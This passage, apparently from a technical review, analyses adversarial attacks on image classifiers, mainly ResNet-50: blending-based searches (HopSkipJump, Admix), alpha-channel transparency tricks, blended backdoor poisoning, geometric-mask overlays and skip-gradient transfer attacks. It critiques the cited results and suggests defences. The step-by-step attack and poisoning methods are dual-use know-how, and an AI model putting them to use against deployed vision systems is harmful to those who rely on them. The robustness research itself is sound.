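Opacity alone does not establish how noticeable a blended perturbation is to people, so that has to be tested with participants. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) compares a cartoon of Hello Kitty with a random pattern, both blended at a ratio of 0.2. The cartoon is clearly visible, like a watermark, while the random pattern is hard to notice. Goodman and Wei assert that a cat at 20% weight remains recognisable to the naked eye, but they report no test with participants,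 and they knew what they were looking for.

A useful check is to show the blended images to people who have not seen the originals, ask them to label each image from the same list the network uses, and keep only the images that most of them label correctly. The network's accuracy on those images then measures the gap between people and the network. Without this check, accuracy may be low only because the overlay hid the object from people too.

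### HopSkipJump: blending as a search

Blending can also be a step in an attack whose final perturbation is small. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) presents such an attack for an attacker who sees only the label the network returns, not its probabilities or gradients. In the steps that follow, x* is the original image.

1. Find any image with a wrong label. For a targeted attack this can be a photograph of the target class. For an untargeted one, according to *Back in Black* (2021), the attack adds random noise to x* until the label changes.
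2. Blend that image with x* and adjust the opacity by binary search. If the halfway blend still has a wrong label, try a blend closer to x*; if not, try one further away. The search ends at an image just across the decision boundary.
3. Estimate the gradient there. Add many small random perturbations u to the boundary image, query the label of each result, and average the perturbations, counting those that give a wrong label as +u and the others as −u.
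4. Take a step in the estimated direction, deeper into the wrong class, and return to step 2.

In one formula, with v for the estimated direction and ξ for the step size, each round computes

xₜ₊₁ = αₜx* + (1 − αₜ)(xₜ + ξₜvₜ)

Here again α is the weight of the original image. According to *PopSkipJump* (2021), which adapts the attack to classifiers with random outputs, the original version stops its binary search when the interval's width reaches d^(−3/2) times the distance between the two images, where d is the number of inputs. For 150,528 inputs, the search takes only about 26 queries.

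The search must come before the gradient estimate because the estimate works only near the boundary. Deep inside a class, no small perturbation changes the label, so all the votes have the same sign and the random directions average to almost zero. At the boundary, about half of the directions change the label, and the average points across the boundary.

The three-input classifier used earlier for FGSM shows the effect. Its dog image is (0.60, 0.30, 0.05) with a score of 0.35, and the label is cat when the score falls below zero. The starting point is a cat image, (0.20, 0.60, 0.30), with a score of −1.10. The score changes linearly as the two images are blended, and it reaches zero when the cat image is overlaid on the dog image at an opacity of 0.35/1.45, or 0.24. That blend is 0.135 from the dog image in L2 distance. If the gradient estimate is exact, a step of length 0.135 followed by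 another blend with the dog image gives a boundary point 0.102 from the dog image, close to the smallest possible distance of 0.094.

On a real network the estimate is noisy and the boundary is curved, so the attack needs many more rounds. As the distance shrinks, less of the starting photograph remains. The final perturbation belongs with the gradient-based ones, although the attacker never had access to a gradient.

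### Admix: blending while computing gradients

Another use of blending is to improve transfer from a surrogate network to one the attacker can't inspect. Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Admix*, start from an iterative version of FGSM that accumulates gradients over successive steps. At each step, they compute the gradient on altered copies of the image:

γ(x + ηx′)

where x′ is a random image from another class, η is 0.2, and γ scales the brightness of the whole. The two weights do not add up to 1, so this is not strictly a blend as defined above. With three added images and five values of γ, every step averages 15 gradients, all of them for the loss on the original label. The attack then adds the sign step to x itself. None of the other images appears in the finished picture.

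Wang and colleagues ran ten steps on 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16 levels, four times the usual budget. The table shows the share of images misclassified when the surrogate was Inception-v3, an ImageNet network with a different design from ResNet.

| Gradient computed on | Inception-v3 (the surrogate) | ResNet-101 (transfer) |
|---|---|---|
| The image alone | 100.0% | 35.7% |
| Mixup of images and labels | 71.8% | 39.0% |
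| Darkened copies of the image | 100.0% | 62.7% |
| Darkened copies with other images added (Admix) | 100.0% | 75.2% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because setting η to 0 turns Admix into the method in the row above. Adding other images therefore accounts for the difference of 12.5 percentage points between them. Ordinary mixup did much worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because mixup gives the second image too much weight and its mixed labels bring in the gradient of another class.

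*Rethinking Mixup for Improving the Adversarial Transferability* (2023) explains the gain by arguing that perturbed images transfer better when they lie where the decision boundaries of several other classes meet, and that the added images push them towards there. On this account, Admix's small η keeps the gradient accurate but also limits the push. The paper's own attack mixes two images, treating neither as the main one, and computes a separate gradient for each.

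### Transparency attacks

Image formats such as PNG can store a fourth number for each pixel, the alpha channel, which gives the opacity of the picture itself. To display the file, a viewer composites it onto a background, usually white:

displayed value = A × stored value + (1 − A) × background

This is the blending formula again. But much classification software simply discards A and passes the stored colours to the network. Xia and Chen, in *AlphaDog*, a paper from a 2025 security conference, use the discrepancy to give a person one picture and the network another. The attacker stores the picture meant for the network and then chooses A so that a white background produces the picture meant for people:

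A = (1 − displayed value) / (1 − stored value)

If the stored value is 0.1 and the person should see 0.7, A is 0.3/0.9, or 0.33. The viewer shows 0.33 × 0.1 + 0.67 × 1 = 0.7, and the network receives 0.1.

Since A can't exceed 1, the network's picture must be darker than the person's at every pixel. The attack is also limited to greyscale regions, because a colour pixel has three values to match and the attacker has only one A. Some viewers use a grey background, which can expose the hidden picture, so Xia and Chen keep that picture's values below 0.2.

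They examined 80 open-source models and 20 commercial services and found that 98 of the 100 discard the alpha channel. Their images succeeded every time on systems that accepted the file format. All 20 participants in their human test identified the intended picture and noticed nothing odd. McKee and Noever (2024) had described the same trick a year earlier in *Transparency Attacks* and listed a ResNet-50 among the models it fooled. McKee and Noever found the alpha values with an iterative optimiser, although the formula above gives them in one division.

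The 100% success rate does not measure the robustness of ResNet-50, because the network receives a clear picture of a husky and correctly classifies it as "husky". The fault is in the software that prepared the input. The attack also falls outside the definition of a blended perturbation, which requires the blend to reach the network, because only the person sees the blend.

To fix this, the software should composite the file first and then discard the alpha channel, so that the network receives the picture shown on the screen. Noever and McKee (2024), in *Exploiting Alpha Transparency in Language and Vision-Based AI Systems*, claim that a fix requires retraining and changes to the architecture. That seems wrong, because compositing is one line of arithmetic before the network, which still receives the same three channels.

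The background still matters, however, because if the software composites onto black while people view the file on white, the two pictures differ by 1 − A at each pixel, and an attacker can exploit the difference. Xia and Chen worked out the required values and made 500 images for the two services that composite. It is safer to flatten the file once, on arrival, and use that copy for both display and classification.

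### Blended backdoors

In a blended backdoor, the attacker blends a chosen pattern into some of the training images and gives them all the same target label. The network learns to associate the pattern with that label. Later, the attacker blends the pattern into any new image to get the target label.

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* reports that 115 poisoned images were enough to plant a backdoor. When the Hello Kitty cartoon was blended into the poisoned training images at a ratio of 0.02, the attack succeeded 83% of the time. That ratio changes each pixel value by at most about 5 levels, which is barely outside the usual L-infinity budget. The random pattern needed a ratio of 0.2 in training, and attacks with it could succeed more than 97% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed close to that of a network trained on clean data, so a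 routine accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor.

Transparent files can also poison training data. McKee and Noever trained a small network on two sets of aeroplane pictures that looked identical to human viewers, though one set had a mushroom cloud in the stored colours. The network separated the sets with 100% accuracy, as one would expect, since its inputs were quite different.

The image that triggers a backdoor is fully a blend, and the network receives that blend as input. However, the backdoor depends on an association that the attacker planted, whereas an attack on an undefended ResNet-50 exploits what the network learned from ordinary photographs. In NIST's terms, the backdoor is poisoning, not evasion. To tell the two apart, one can test the same overlay on a network with the same architecture trained on clean data. If that network still gives the right labels, the weakness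 came from the poisoned images and not from blending itself.

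## What overlays do to ResNet-50: the geometric-mask experiments

Overlays can also fool an unpoisoned ResNet-50. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, drew semi-transparent grids of circles and polygons over the ImageNet validation images and tested 36 image classifiers on the results. Making the overlays required no gradients from any network. With circles at 55% opacity, ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.6% of the images it had labelled correctly without the overlay.

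### Masks borrowed from CAPTCHAs

The masks imitate puzzles from hCaptcha, a service websites use to tell people from bots. Some of these puzzles cover photographs with a grid of coloured shapes, but people can still recognise what is in them. Jabary, Kuzhagaliyev and colleagues (*Seeing Through the Mask*, 2024) labelled 1,600 of these pictures by hand, rebuilt three of the patterns in software (circles, diamonds and squares) and added a fourth, "knit", made of overlapping diamonds.

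In one test, circles at 19% opacity lowered the accuracy of a network labelled "ResNet" by 31.0 percentage points, while four newer networks lost between 5.8 and 13.0. At 66% opacity, "ResNet" had the smallest loss of the five, 63.4 points, probably because it had almost no accuracy left to lose. A drop in percentage points can't exceed the accuracy a network starts with, so attack success rate is the better measure for comparing networks.

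The "ResNet" in these tests is ResNet50x64, a related model that is much larger than ResNet-50 and was trained on captioned images, so its results don't apply to the standard ResNet-50.

Image size seems to matter a good deal. Circles at 20% opacity lowered ResNet50x64's accuracy by 19.7 points on full-size pictures and by 63.5 points on pictures shrunk to 128 × 128 pixels. Some of that gap comes from the choice of images, because the full-size test used only pictures that every network had labelled correctly.

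Jabary and colleagues describe the masked pictures as solvable by humans but did not test this with people. They relied on a quality score that combines four measures of similarity to the original, using weights they chose. The circle mask scores 0.45 at an opacity of 50/255 and only 0.07 at 170/255, so by their own measure the strongest attacks leave little of the original picture.

The master's thesis *Rethinking Adversarial Examples* (Jabary, 2025) calls the same network an outlier because it was unusually sensitive to the diamond and knit masks. It also introduces a mask generator with settings for the number of sides, the shapes per row and column, the number of nested shapes, and colour. In a search of 96 combinations on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images in ten classes, the most effective had four shapes per row and two nested shapes, and triangles were slightly more effective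 than other polygons.

Jabary also evaluated an adversarially trained ResNet-50 but excluded it "due to its poor performance". Its results would have helped show whether a defence against gradient-based perturbations also helps against overlays.

### How to read a mask's name

Zimmerli and colleagues use the old circle mask and a set of masks from the generator. A generated mask has a name such as 3-4-2 C1:

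- 3 is the number of sides of each polygon, so the shapes are triangles.
- 4 is the number of polygons in each row and each column, which makes 16 positions.
- 2 is the number of concentric polygons at each position.
- C1 is the colour scheme.

The mask 6-7-2 C1 therefore has 49 pairs of nested hexagons in the same colours. C2 and C3 are other colour schemes, but C4 means the mask is rotated by 45 degrees. Opacity comes next, on a scale from 0 to 255, where 128 is about 50%.

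### Attack success rates

The ResNet-50 in this study had a clean accuracy of 80.0%. The table compares it with two of the most robust networks, both with clean accuracies of about 87%. Swinv2-L, trained on 14 million labelled images, is a transformer, a design that divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. DINOv2-G is a larger transformer trained without labels on 142 million curated images.

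| Mask (colour scheme C1 for polygons) | Opacity | ResNet-50 | Swinv2-L | DINOv2-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 50 | 40.5% | 6.8% | 4.7% |
| Circle | 80 | 83.7% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| Circle | 110 | 97.7% | 10.2% | 14.4% |
| Circle | 140 | 99.6% | 12.2% | 26.6% |
| 3-4-2 | 64 | 33.7% | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| 3-4-2 | 96 | 62.1% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| 3-4-2 | 128 | 92.2% | 7.9% | 5.8% |
| 3-4-5 | 128 | 87.7% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
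| 3-7-2 | 128 | 99.1% | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| 6-4-2 | 128 | 99.0% | 17.6% | 9.8% |
| 6-7-2 | 128 | 99.6% | 47.2% | 18.3% |

Raising the circle mask's opacity from 20% to 31% doubles ResNet-50's failures. At 20% opacity, the network labels about 48% of all images correctly (80.0% × 0.595), not counting the few it gets right only with the mask. At 55%, it labels about 0.3% correctly. Gradient-based attacks lower accuracy as much within a perturbation limit of 4/255, but they need the network's weights.

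Polygon density affects the success rate more than nesting does. Going from four polygons per row to seven raises the success rate against Swinv2-L from 7.9% to 25.8%, while going from two nested triangles to five hardly changes it. Hexagons also had higher success rates than triangles on all three networks, although the thesis had found that the number of sides made little difference. Coverage could explain the hexagons' advantage, because a hexagon covers exactly twice the area of a triangle if the generator draws both to the same radius. A fair test of shape would hold the covered area constant.

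The two robust networks have different weaknesses. Swinv2-L fails less often than DINOv2-G under high-opacity circles (12.2% against 26.6%) but more than twice as often under the 6-7-2 mask. So even among overlays, robustness to one pattern is a poor guide to robustness to another.

ResNet-50's weakness is also fairly specific to certain changes. Zimmerli and colleagues ran four other groups of tests, and the next table compares the average attack success rate against ResNet-50 in each group with the mean for all 36 networks.

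| Change to the image | ResNet-50 | Mean of 36 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness | 7.4% | 8.0% |
| Object cut out and placed on a new background | 19.7% | 23.0% |
| Common corruptions such as noise and blur | 39.3% | 26.2% |
| Paintings, sketches and other renditions | 56.5% | 27.1% |
| Circle masks | 80.4% | 49.0% |
| Polygon masks | 81.9% | 45.2% |

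ResNet-50 is slightly better than average on colour shifts and new backgrounds, but only two of the 36 networks do worse than it on circle masks and only one does worse on polygon masks. Its age and low accuracy can't fully explain this, because several networks with lower clean accuracy resist the masks far better. Convolution can't fully explain it either, because ConvNeXt-L, a newer and larger convolutional network, fails on 49.6% of images under the strongest circle mask, half ResNet-50's rate.

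Training on blended photographs may not have helped either. This network's clean accuracy of 80.0% suggests that its weights came from a modern training procedure, which may well have included Mixup.

### People and networks under the same mask

Zimmerli and colleagues also tested whether people can still recognise the masked pictures. They used the 6-7-2 C1 mask on ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten visually distinct classes. Six people each labelled 25 random images at each opacity, without a time limit. The networks labelled the whole collection and could choose only among the same ten classes. ResNet50-v1 is a version the researchers fine-tuned on masked images.

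| Accuracy at opacity | 0 | 64 | 96 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 100.0% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 89.3% | 52.1% | 26.2% |
| ResNet50-v1 | 99.9% | 99.1% | 97.4% | 87.2% |
| ViT-B-16 | 99.7% | 98.2% | 90.0% | 59.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B-16 | 99.3% | 96.3% | 87.4% | 69.1% |
| DINOv2-B | 100.0% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 86.5% |

At opacity 128, people still recognise most of the pictures, but the ordinary ResNet-50 gets most of them wrong. Their accuracy differs by 67 percentage points, far too much to be due to chance in a small sample.

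The comparison with the better networks is much weaker. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that people consistently outperformed every network, including the fine-tuned one, but their own figures contradict this. At opacity 64, three of the five networks outscored people, and at 96 ResNet50-v1 was still ahead. People led every network only at 128, where they beat ResNet50-v1 by about six points.

The six-point difference is based on only 150 answers per level, from six people and 25 images, so 93.3% means ten mistakes. If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 88% to 96%, just above ResNet50-v1's 87.2%. The true uncertainty is larger because answers from the same person, or about the same picture, are not independent.

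The paper also claims that, at opacity 128, the best networks misclassified about 13% of images that humans correctly identify. But the 13% is the networks' error rate on the whole collection, most of which people did not label. Supporting the claim would require comparing people and networks image by image.

A more serious limit of the human test is that it used only ten classes. Under the same mask at the same opacity, ResNet-50 kept 26.2% accuracy with ten classes but almost none with a thousand, and people would probably find the longer list harder too. The test also omitted the circle mask, which produced the best-known failures of ResNet-50 in these experiments. The human results show that people can still make easy distinctions under one dense mask, but they don't establish that the original label still applies to every image counted in the 99.6%.

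### Fine-tuning ResNet-50 on masks

ResNet50-v1 shows how much of the weakness a little training can remove. Zimmerli and colleagues started from pretrained weights and trained all of the network's layers for three more epochs (passes through the training images), with a mask at opacity 64 on half the images. They describe three versions:

| Version | Masks in training | Colour schemes |
|---|---|---|
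| ResNet50-v1 | 3-4-2 | C1 |
| ResNet50-v2 | 3-4-2 | C1 and C2 |
| ResNet50-v3 | Random choice of polygon settings | C1 and C2 |

The paper calls this adversarial fine-tuning. It isn't adversarial training in the strict sense, because the software draws the masks without using the current network's loss.

Version v1 was fine-tuned only on triangles, in a four-by-four grid at 25% opacity, but it scored 87.2% in the ten-class test under seven rows of hexagons at 50% opacity, compared with 26.2% for the original network. The other shape tests gave similar results. Under masks of five-sided and twenty-sided polygons in the C1 colours, every fine-tuned version had an attack success rate below 16%, while the original ResNet-50 had rates of 38.7% and 46.8%. Changing the number of polygons per row or the number of nested polygons also made little difference.

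The fine-tuned networks handled the mask rotated by 45 degrees well, but this was a fairly undemanding test because the same mask was the weakest attack on the original ResNet-50, with a success rate of 25.8%. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the rotated mask leaves part of the image uncovered.

New colours hurt performance much more. Version v1 failed more often under C2 and C3, neither of which it had seen, while v2, trained on C1 and C2, did well on both. All the versions got worse under C3, v1 most of all. The paper's interpretation is that networks learn to handle geometry and colour separately. A simpler possibility is that v1 learned to discount a few particular colours, which would help with any shape in those colours but not with shapes in other colours. Training on one shape in many colours, and on many shapes in one colour, would help distinguish these explanations.

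"ResNet50-v4" had the best results under new colours, beating the other versions by 18% on two masks whose shapes and colours were all new. The paper's table of training configurations doesn't list a v4. The description of v4, random masks in two colour schemes, matches v3, so the name may be a mistake. But the text also discusses v3 separately, so it is unclear which network produced the result.

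The fine-tuned versions have clean accuracies between 75% and 77% on ImageNet, against 80.0% for the original. The masks may not be responsible for this drop of three to five points. Three epochs of plain training could have undone some of the gains from a more elaborate original procedure, and the new accuracies are close to the 76.13% of PyTorch's older weights. None of the three versions is a control with the same extra training on unmasked images, so the effect of the masks can't be separated from the effect of the training.

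The researchers also did not attack the fine-tuned networks with FGSM or PGD, so these networks could resist polygons and still have no resistance to a perturbation of 4/255.

### Does more training data help?

To explain the differences among the 36 networks, Zimmerli and colleagues averaged each network's attack success rate (ASR) over the six groups of tests and fitted straight lines to the logarithms of two quantities: D, the number of training images, and P, the number of parameters. Fitted one at a time, these give

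ASR = 55.53 − 3.16 log₁₀ D

ASR = 141.18 − 13.39 log₁₀ P

Ten times as much data therefore goes with an average ASR 3.2 percentage points lower, and ten times as many parameters with one 13.4 points lower. The trouble is that larger networks also tend to have more training data. The correlation between the two sizes is 0.59, so a line fitted to data alone also picks up some of the effect of network size. Fitting both together gives

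ASR = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀ D − 12.53 log₁₀ P

The coefficient for data has shrunk by 85%. Going from ResNet-50's 1.2 million images to 22 billion now predicts an improvement of only 2 points, compared with 13 or 14 from the single-variable fit, but the abstract still gives the single-variable figures. Zimmerli and colleagues defend both fits by arguing that nobody trains a huge network on a tiny dataset in practice. That is a fair defence if the aim is to predict how robust a typical network will be, but deciding whether to collect more images for a given network requires knowing the separate effect of data.

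The joint fit uses principal component analysis, which replaces the two correlated logarithms with two uncorrelated combinations of them. If both combinations are kept, the result is the same as an ordinary regression on the original logarithms, and the coefficients are just as uncertain. The paper gives no error bars for the coefficients.

The joint fit misses differences between individual networks. DINOv2-S has 22.8 million parameters, slightly fewer than ResNet-50, and the formula predicts an ASR of about 42% for both. The actual averages are 33% for DINOv2-S and 48% for ResNet-50. Size doesn't explain this 15-point difference. The two networks also differ in architecture, training method and data, so this comparison can't show which of them is responsible.

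Size seems to explain much of DINOv2-G's advantage under the masks. The smaller DINOv2-S, trained on the same 142 million images, fails on 95.0% of pictures under the strongest circle mask, close to ResNet-50's 99.6%. The failure rate falls to 77.8%, 43.6% and 26.6% as the DINOv2 networks grow to 1.14 billion parameters.

More data may still help more than the joint fit implies. Two CLIP-family networks, which learn from images paired with text, have nearly the same design and selected images the same way, but one was trained on 400 million images and the other on 2.5 billion. Their average ASRs are 27.1% and 24.3%, a drop of about 3.5 points per tenfold increase in data. This is close to the simple line and nearly eight times the joint estimate, but it comes from only one pair.

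The source of the training data also affects the fits. The slope was about −4.4 both for networks trained on web-crawled images and for the rest, steeper than the −3.16 for all networks together. Web-crawled datasets are larger but go with a higher ASR at a given size, so pooling the groups flattens the line. The paper extends the separate lines to an ASR of zero and estimates that the better group would need 263 trillion images. No dataset of that size exists, and the data give no evidence that the trend stays linear that far.

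The paper's preferred explanation is that data quality matters more than quantity, with DINOv2 as the main example. That may be right, but DINOv2 also has its own training method, which could also explain its results. The closest available comparison gives the data-quality explanation little support. Two CLIP networks of the same design, each trained on 400 million images from a different collection, have average ASRs within a percentage point of each other. A proper test would train one architecture with one method on collections that differ only in size or only in how the images were selected.

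## What residual connections change

Kaiming He and colleagues added residual connections to make deep networks easier to train. These connections also give the gradient short routes from the loss back to the image, which an attacker can use to make perturbations that transfer better to other networks. It is much less clear whether residual connections make a network easier to fool directly, because networks with and without them usually also differ in training and size.

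### The gradient as a sum over paths

Let z₀ be the output of the stem and zᵢ the output of block i. Ignoring the ReLU at the end of each block for now,

zᵢ = zᵢ₋₁ + Fᵢ(zᵢ₋₁)

A small change in a block's input reaches the output once through the shortcut, unaltered, and once through the residual branch Fᵢ. The block's matrix of derivatives is therefore I + Jᵢ, where I is the identity matrix and Jᵢ holds the derivatives of Fᵢ. By the chain rule, the gradient that arrives back at the stem is

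∂L/∂z₀ = ∂L/∂z₁₆ · (I + J₁₆)(I + J₁₅) ⋯ (I + J₁)

Multiplying out the last three factors gives eight terms:

(I + J₃)(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₃ + J₂J₁ + J₃J₁ + J₃J₂ + J₃J₂J₁

Each term is a path that passes through some residual branches and skips the rest. Every extra block doubles the number of paths, so ResNet-50's 16 blocks give 2¹⁶, or 65,536, paths.

In the first block of each of the four stages, a small convolution replaces the identity shortcut, so the factor is Pᵢ + Jᵢ, where Pᵢ represents that convolution and its batch normalisation. The ReLU after each addition also sets some entries of the gradient to zero. Neither the shortcut convolutions nor the ReLUs change the number of paths. Even the shortest path has six layers with weights: the stem's convolution, the four shortcut convolutions and the final linear layer. The longest has all 48 convolutions of the residual branches,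 plus the first and last layers.

Suppose three residual blocks each take and return a single number, and each block's branch has a derivative of 0.5. The shortcut adds 1 to each block's derivative, so the gradient through all three is 1.5³ = 3.375. Of this, 1 comes from the shortcuts alone, 1.5 from paths through one branch, 0.75 from paths through two, and 0.125 from the path through all three. Without shortcuts, the gradient would be only 0.125.

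One backward pass sums the gradient over all the paths through the network, so an attacker doesn't have to list them. Shortcuts also make the gradient less likely to become too small to use before it reaches the pixels. A very deep network without shortcuts might resist PGD only because its gradient is too small, which would be gradient masking rather than robustness.

### Most of the gradient takes short paths

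Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, measured how much gradient flows through paths of each length in a 110-layer network with 54 blocks, trained on CIFAR-10. For each length k, they picked k blocks at random and sent the gradient only through the residual branch in those blocks and only through the shortcut in the others. The gradient's size fell roughly exponentially with k. They then multiplied the average size by the number of paths of each length and found that almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 residual branches, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

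This calculation adds up the sizes of the gradients and ignores their directions, so it doesn't account for paths whose gradients cancel. But a second experiment supports the conclusion. Veit and colleagues trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch, which kept the paths short. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, a difference that was not statistically significant.

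The middle of that range is 11 of 54 branches, or about a fifth. If ResNet-50's branches weakened the gradient at the same rate, most of its gradient would pass through about three of its 16 branches. This is a rough estimate because ResNet-50 has wider blocks with three convolutions each.

Veit and colleagues also found that deleting any one residual branch from the trained network made no noticeable difference, except in the blocks that reduce the image's resolution. Deleting any layer from a 15-layer plain network, by contrast, lowered its accuracy to chance. They conclude that a residual network behaves like an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are combined. The gradient at a given image is exactly a sum over paths, but describing the network's output that way is only an analogy, because each branch is nonlinear and receives the combined result of all earlier blocks.

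*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) supports the emphasis on short paths. A 14-layer network with ten parallel branches per block had a 6.42% error on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.61% for a 110-layer residual network with the same number of parameters. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) argues that the ensemble behaviour changes during training, mostly through the scaling factor in batch normalisation. If that factor doubles in every branch, the weight of a path through k branches is multiplied by 2ᵏ, so longer paths contribute relatively more.

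### The skip gradient method

An attacker can change the balance between paths without retraining anything. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, first tried this on ResNet-18, using its gradients to attack VGG19, a plain convolutional network. When they left out the gradient through the last two residual branches, the success rate on VGG19 rose from 52.52% to 62.10%. Their skip gradient method (SGM) weakens the branches instead of removing them, by multiplying each Jᵢ by a decay factor γ between 0 and 1:

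∂L/∂z₀ ≈ ∂L/∂z₁₆ · (I + γJ₁₆)(I + γJ₁₅) ⋯ (I + γJ₁)

The attack is otherwise ordinary PGD, usually with ten steps. In the backward pass, the attacker multiplies the gradient through each block's residual branch by γ and adds it to the unscaled gradient through the shortcut.

A path through k branches is now weighted by γᵏ. With γ = 0.5, the three-block example gives 1 + 0.75 + 0.19 + 0.02, so the shortcuts alone supply 51% of the gradient instead of 30%. The total is smaller, but this doesn't matter because the attack uses only the gradient's signs.

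Wu and colleagues generated perturbations on several surrogate models with γ = 0.5 and tested them on Inception-v3. They used 5,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times the usual one.

| Surrogate | Residual blocks | Success with PGD | Success with SGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 23.2% | 28.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 16 | 24.4% | 43.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 22.8% | 36.7% |
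| ResNet-101 | 33 | 23.0% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 50 | 26.6% | 44.8% |

Every surrogate had labelled all of these images correctly, but Inception-v3 may not have, so each figure could include a few errors that the perturbations did not cause. These would affect both columns equally.

Wu and colleagues infer that perturbations transfer better when the surrogate has more shortcuts. That holds among the last three networks, which share a block design, but perturbations from ResNet-34 transfer better than those from ResNet-50, which has the same number of blocks, and ResNet-101, which has about twice as many. With ordinary PGD there is hardly any trend. Every surrogate they used has shortcuts, so the experiment doesn't show that residual networks produce more transferable perturbations than plain ones do.

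Smaller values of γ work better on ResNets, down to about 0.2. At that setting, perturbations from ResNet-152 fooled Inception-v3 on 57.2% of images, compared with 50.2% for an attack with momentum and 54.0% for one that randomly transforms the image before computing each gradient. The best γ depends mainly on the surrogate, so an attacker can choose it by testing attacks on a second network of their own. SGM also combines well with other methods. On DenseNet-201, which has many more shortcuts, adding SGM to an attack that used both momentum and random transformations raised the success rate on Inception-v3 from 76.7% to 85.7%.

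Wu and colleagues believe that SGM works because shortcuts preserve low-level features, which different networks have in common. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) instead describes SGM as a way to reduce overfitting to the surrogate. One of Wu and colleagues' results suggests that neither explanation is complete. When they attacked the surrogate itself with a single step, SGM beat FGSM at every budget except those below about 2/255. That attack involves no transfer, so the modified gradient must also be a better guide to the loss at some distance from the original image.

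### What later transfer studies found

Wu and colleagues' group extended the method to networks without shortcuts. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, applied it to Inception-v3, whose blocks have parallel branches of different lengths, by multiplying the gradient by γ at each layer with weights. They combined SGM with 35 existing attacks. For one of these, SMI-FRSM, the success rate on VGG16 changed as follows:

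| Surrogate | Without SGM | With SGM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.1% | 88.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 53.7% | 69.4% |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 29.8% | 34.2% |

Inception-v3 gained the most, although it has no shortcuts. The benefit therefore seems to come from favouring short paths in general, and identity shortcuts are just one way to provide them.

One row of the ResNet-50 results looks wrong. PGD with SGM supposedly fooled ResNet-152 on 99.98% of images, up from 54.54% without SGM, while much stronger attacks combined with SGM reached only 93% to 97%. A rate of 99.98% would be normal if the perturbations had been made on ResNet-152 itself, but then the other figures in the row would also be unreliable.

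Wang, Mo and colleagues also prove that, for some γ below 1, an attack points more directly away from the distribution of real data. The proof covers only a single residual block with two inputs and relies on assumptions about the block's derivatives, so it provides little evidence about ResNet-50.

In an independent benchmark, SGM helped, but newer methods did much better. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made perturbations on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and tested them on eight ordinary networks and five defences. Their averages include ResNet-50 itself, where nearly every attack succeeds. Without it, the average success rate is 33.1% for a momentum attack (MI-FGSM) and 42.1% with SGM added. BPA, another method that changes the backward pass, reaches 64.0%. DRA, which Wang, Ge and colleagues describe as aligning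 the surrogate with the data distribution, does best at 85.8%.

The benchmark counts every wrong label as a success, including errors the target would have made without an attack. Such errors probably account for most of the successes against the adversarially trained target, where MI-FGSM scores 40.6%, SGM scores 41.3%, and even a single FGSM step scores 40.0%.

To find what networks have in common, Liang and Pun (2026), in *Fast Preemptive Robustification*, averaged perturbations made for the same image on ten networks, including ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and a vision transformer. They then compared the average with the image's fine detail, extracted with a Laplacian filter. The cosine similarity was about −0.2, compared with close to zero for a single network. The shared part of the perturbations thus tends to weaken edges and textures, which fits Wu and colleagues' low-level explanation.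 But this similarity accounts for only about 4% of the average perturbation's squared length, so most of what the networks share must be something else.

### How a blend passes through the network

The path expansion describes small changes to an image. Blends are usually too large for that, so it is better to follow one forward through the layers. With A(x) for the response to an image x just before the first ReLU, a uniform blend (one with the same opacity at every pixel) still gives the weighted average:

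A((1 − α)x + αo) = (1 − α)A(x) + αA(o)

The first ReLU breaks the equality wherever the picture and the overlay give responses of opposite sign. Say a feature detector responds with u = 2 to the picture and v = −4 to the overlay. At 25% opacity the blended response is 0.5, and the ReLU leaves it at 0.5. Averaging the two responses after the ReLU would have given 1.5. In general, a feature of the picture disappears completely once

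α ≥ u / (u − v)

which here is one third. Weak features disappear first, and overlays with strong opposing responses remove them at lower opacities.

Max-pooling has a similar effect, since the largest value in a blended neighbourhood can't exceed the average of the two separate maxima. The stem's output for a blend is therefore never greater than the average of its outputs for the two images, at any position in any channel. Later convolutions have both positive and negative weights, so their output for a blend can be above or below the average. Shortcuts pass on the mixture they receive, but each residual branch applies more ReLUs to it, which moves the output further from the average.

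A patterned mask breaks the equality even in the first convolution, because the opacity changes within the filter's window. For example, an edge filter that subtracts one pixel from the next gives 0 both on a plain grey area with values 0.4 and 0.4 and on a white overlay. If a white shape at 50% opacity covers only the second pixel, the values become 0.4 and 0.7, and the filter gives 0.3 for an edge that is in neither the picture nor the overlay colour.

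New edges of this kind may help explain the geometric-mask results. Zimmerli and colleagues found that masks with seven polygons per row were more damaging than masks with four. If the shapes shrink to fit the grid, both masks cover the same area, but the denser one has 1.75 times the total outline length. However, going from two nested triangles to five also adds outline but slightly lowered the attack success rate on ResNet-50, so edges can't be the only cause.

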